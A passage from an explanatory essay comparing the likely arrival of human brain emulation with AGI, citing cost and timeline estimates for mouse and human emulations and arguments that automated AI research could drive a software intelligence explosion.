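The recent pace of AI makes it much less likely that emulation will come first. General-purpose models already prove major theorems and do a growing share of AI research. Max Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimates in his Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates are optimistic and depend on success with smaller brains first. Schons thinks the mouse emulation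 could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

AI is also helping emulation, especially neuron tracing, but better software can't make the chemistry of preparing brain tissue much faster. The 2026 memo estimates that if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would still probably take over a year, or about six months if everything went extremely well. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each batch of experiments on learning rules, and researchers would have to test the method on a mouse before scanning a person.

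Some people have proposed speeding up emulation for this reason. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, held a workshop in 2023 on whether faster progress could produce human-like software minds in time to reduce the risk from other AI. The memo's author is sceptical, because such a small field couldn't absorb a billion dollars quickly.

If AGI comes first, little of the algorithmic work will be left for emulations to do. But Shulman's argument about engineers who copy themselves doesn't require emulations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies similar reasoning to AI systems that can do AI research. It argues that soon after such systems exist, companies will be able to run vastly more of them than there are human researchers. These systems would probably cost far less than emulations. They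 also come from what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because their makers already know how to improve them by changing the training.

Emulation has a better chance of coming first if governments halt AI development for decades or if LLMs fall short of AGI. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation falls near the end of the 5 to 25 years that Byrnes allowed for a new approach. Even then, AI developers would probably learn the brain's learning rules before anyone could use them to emulate a person.
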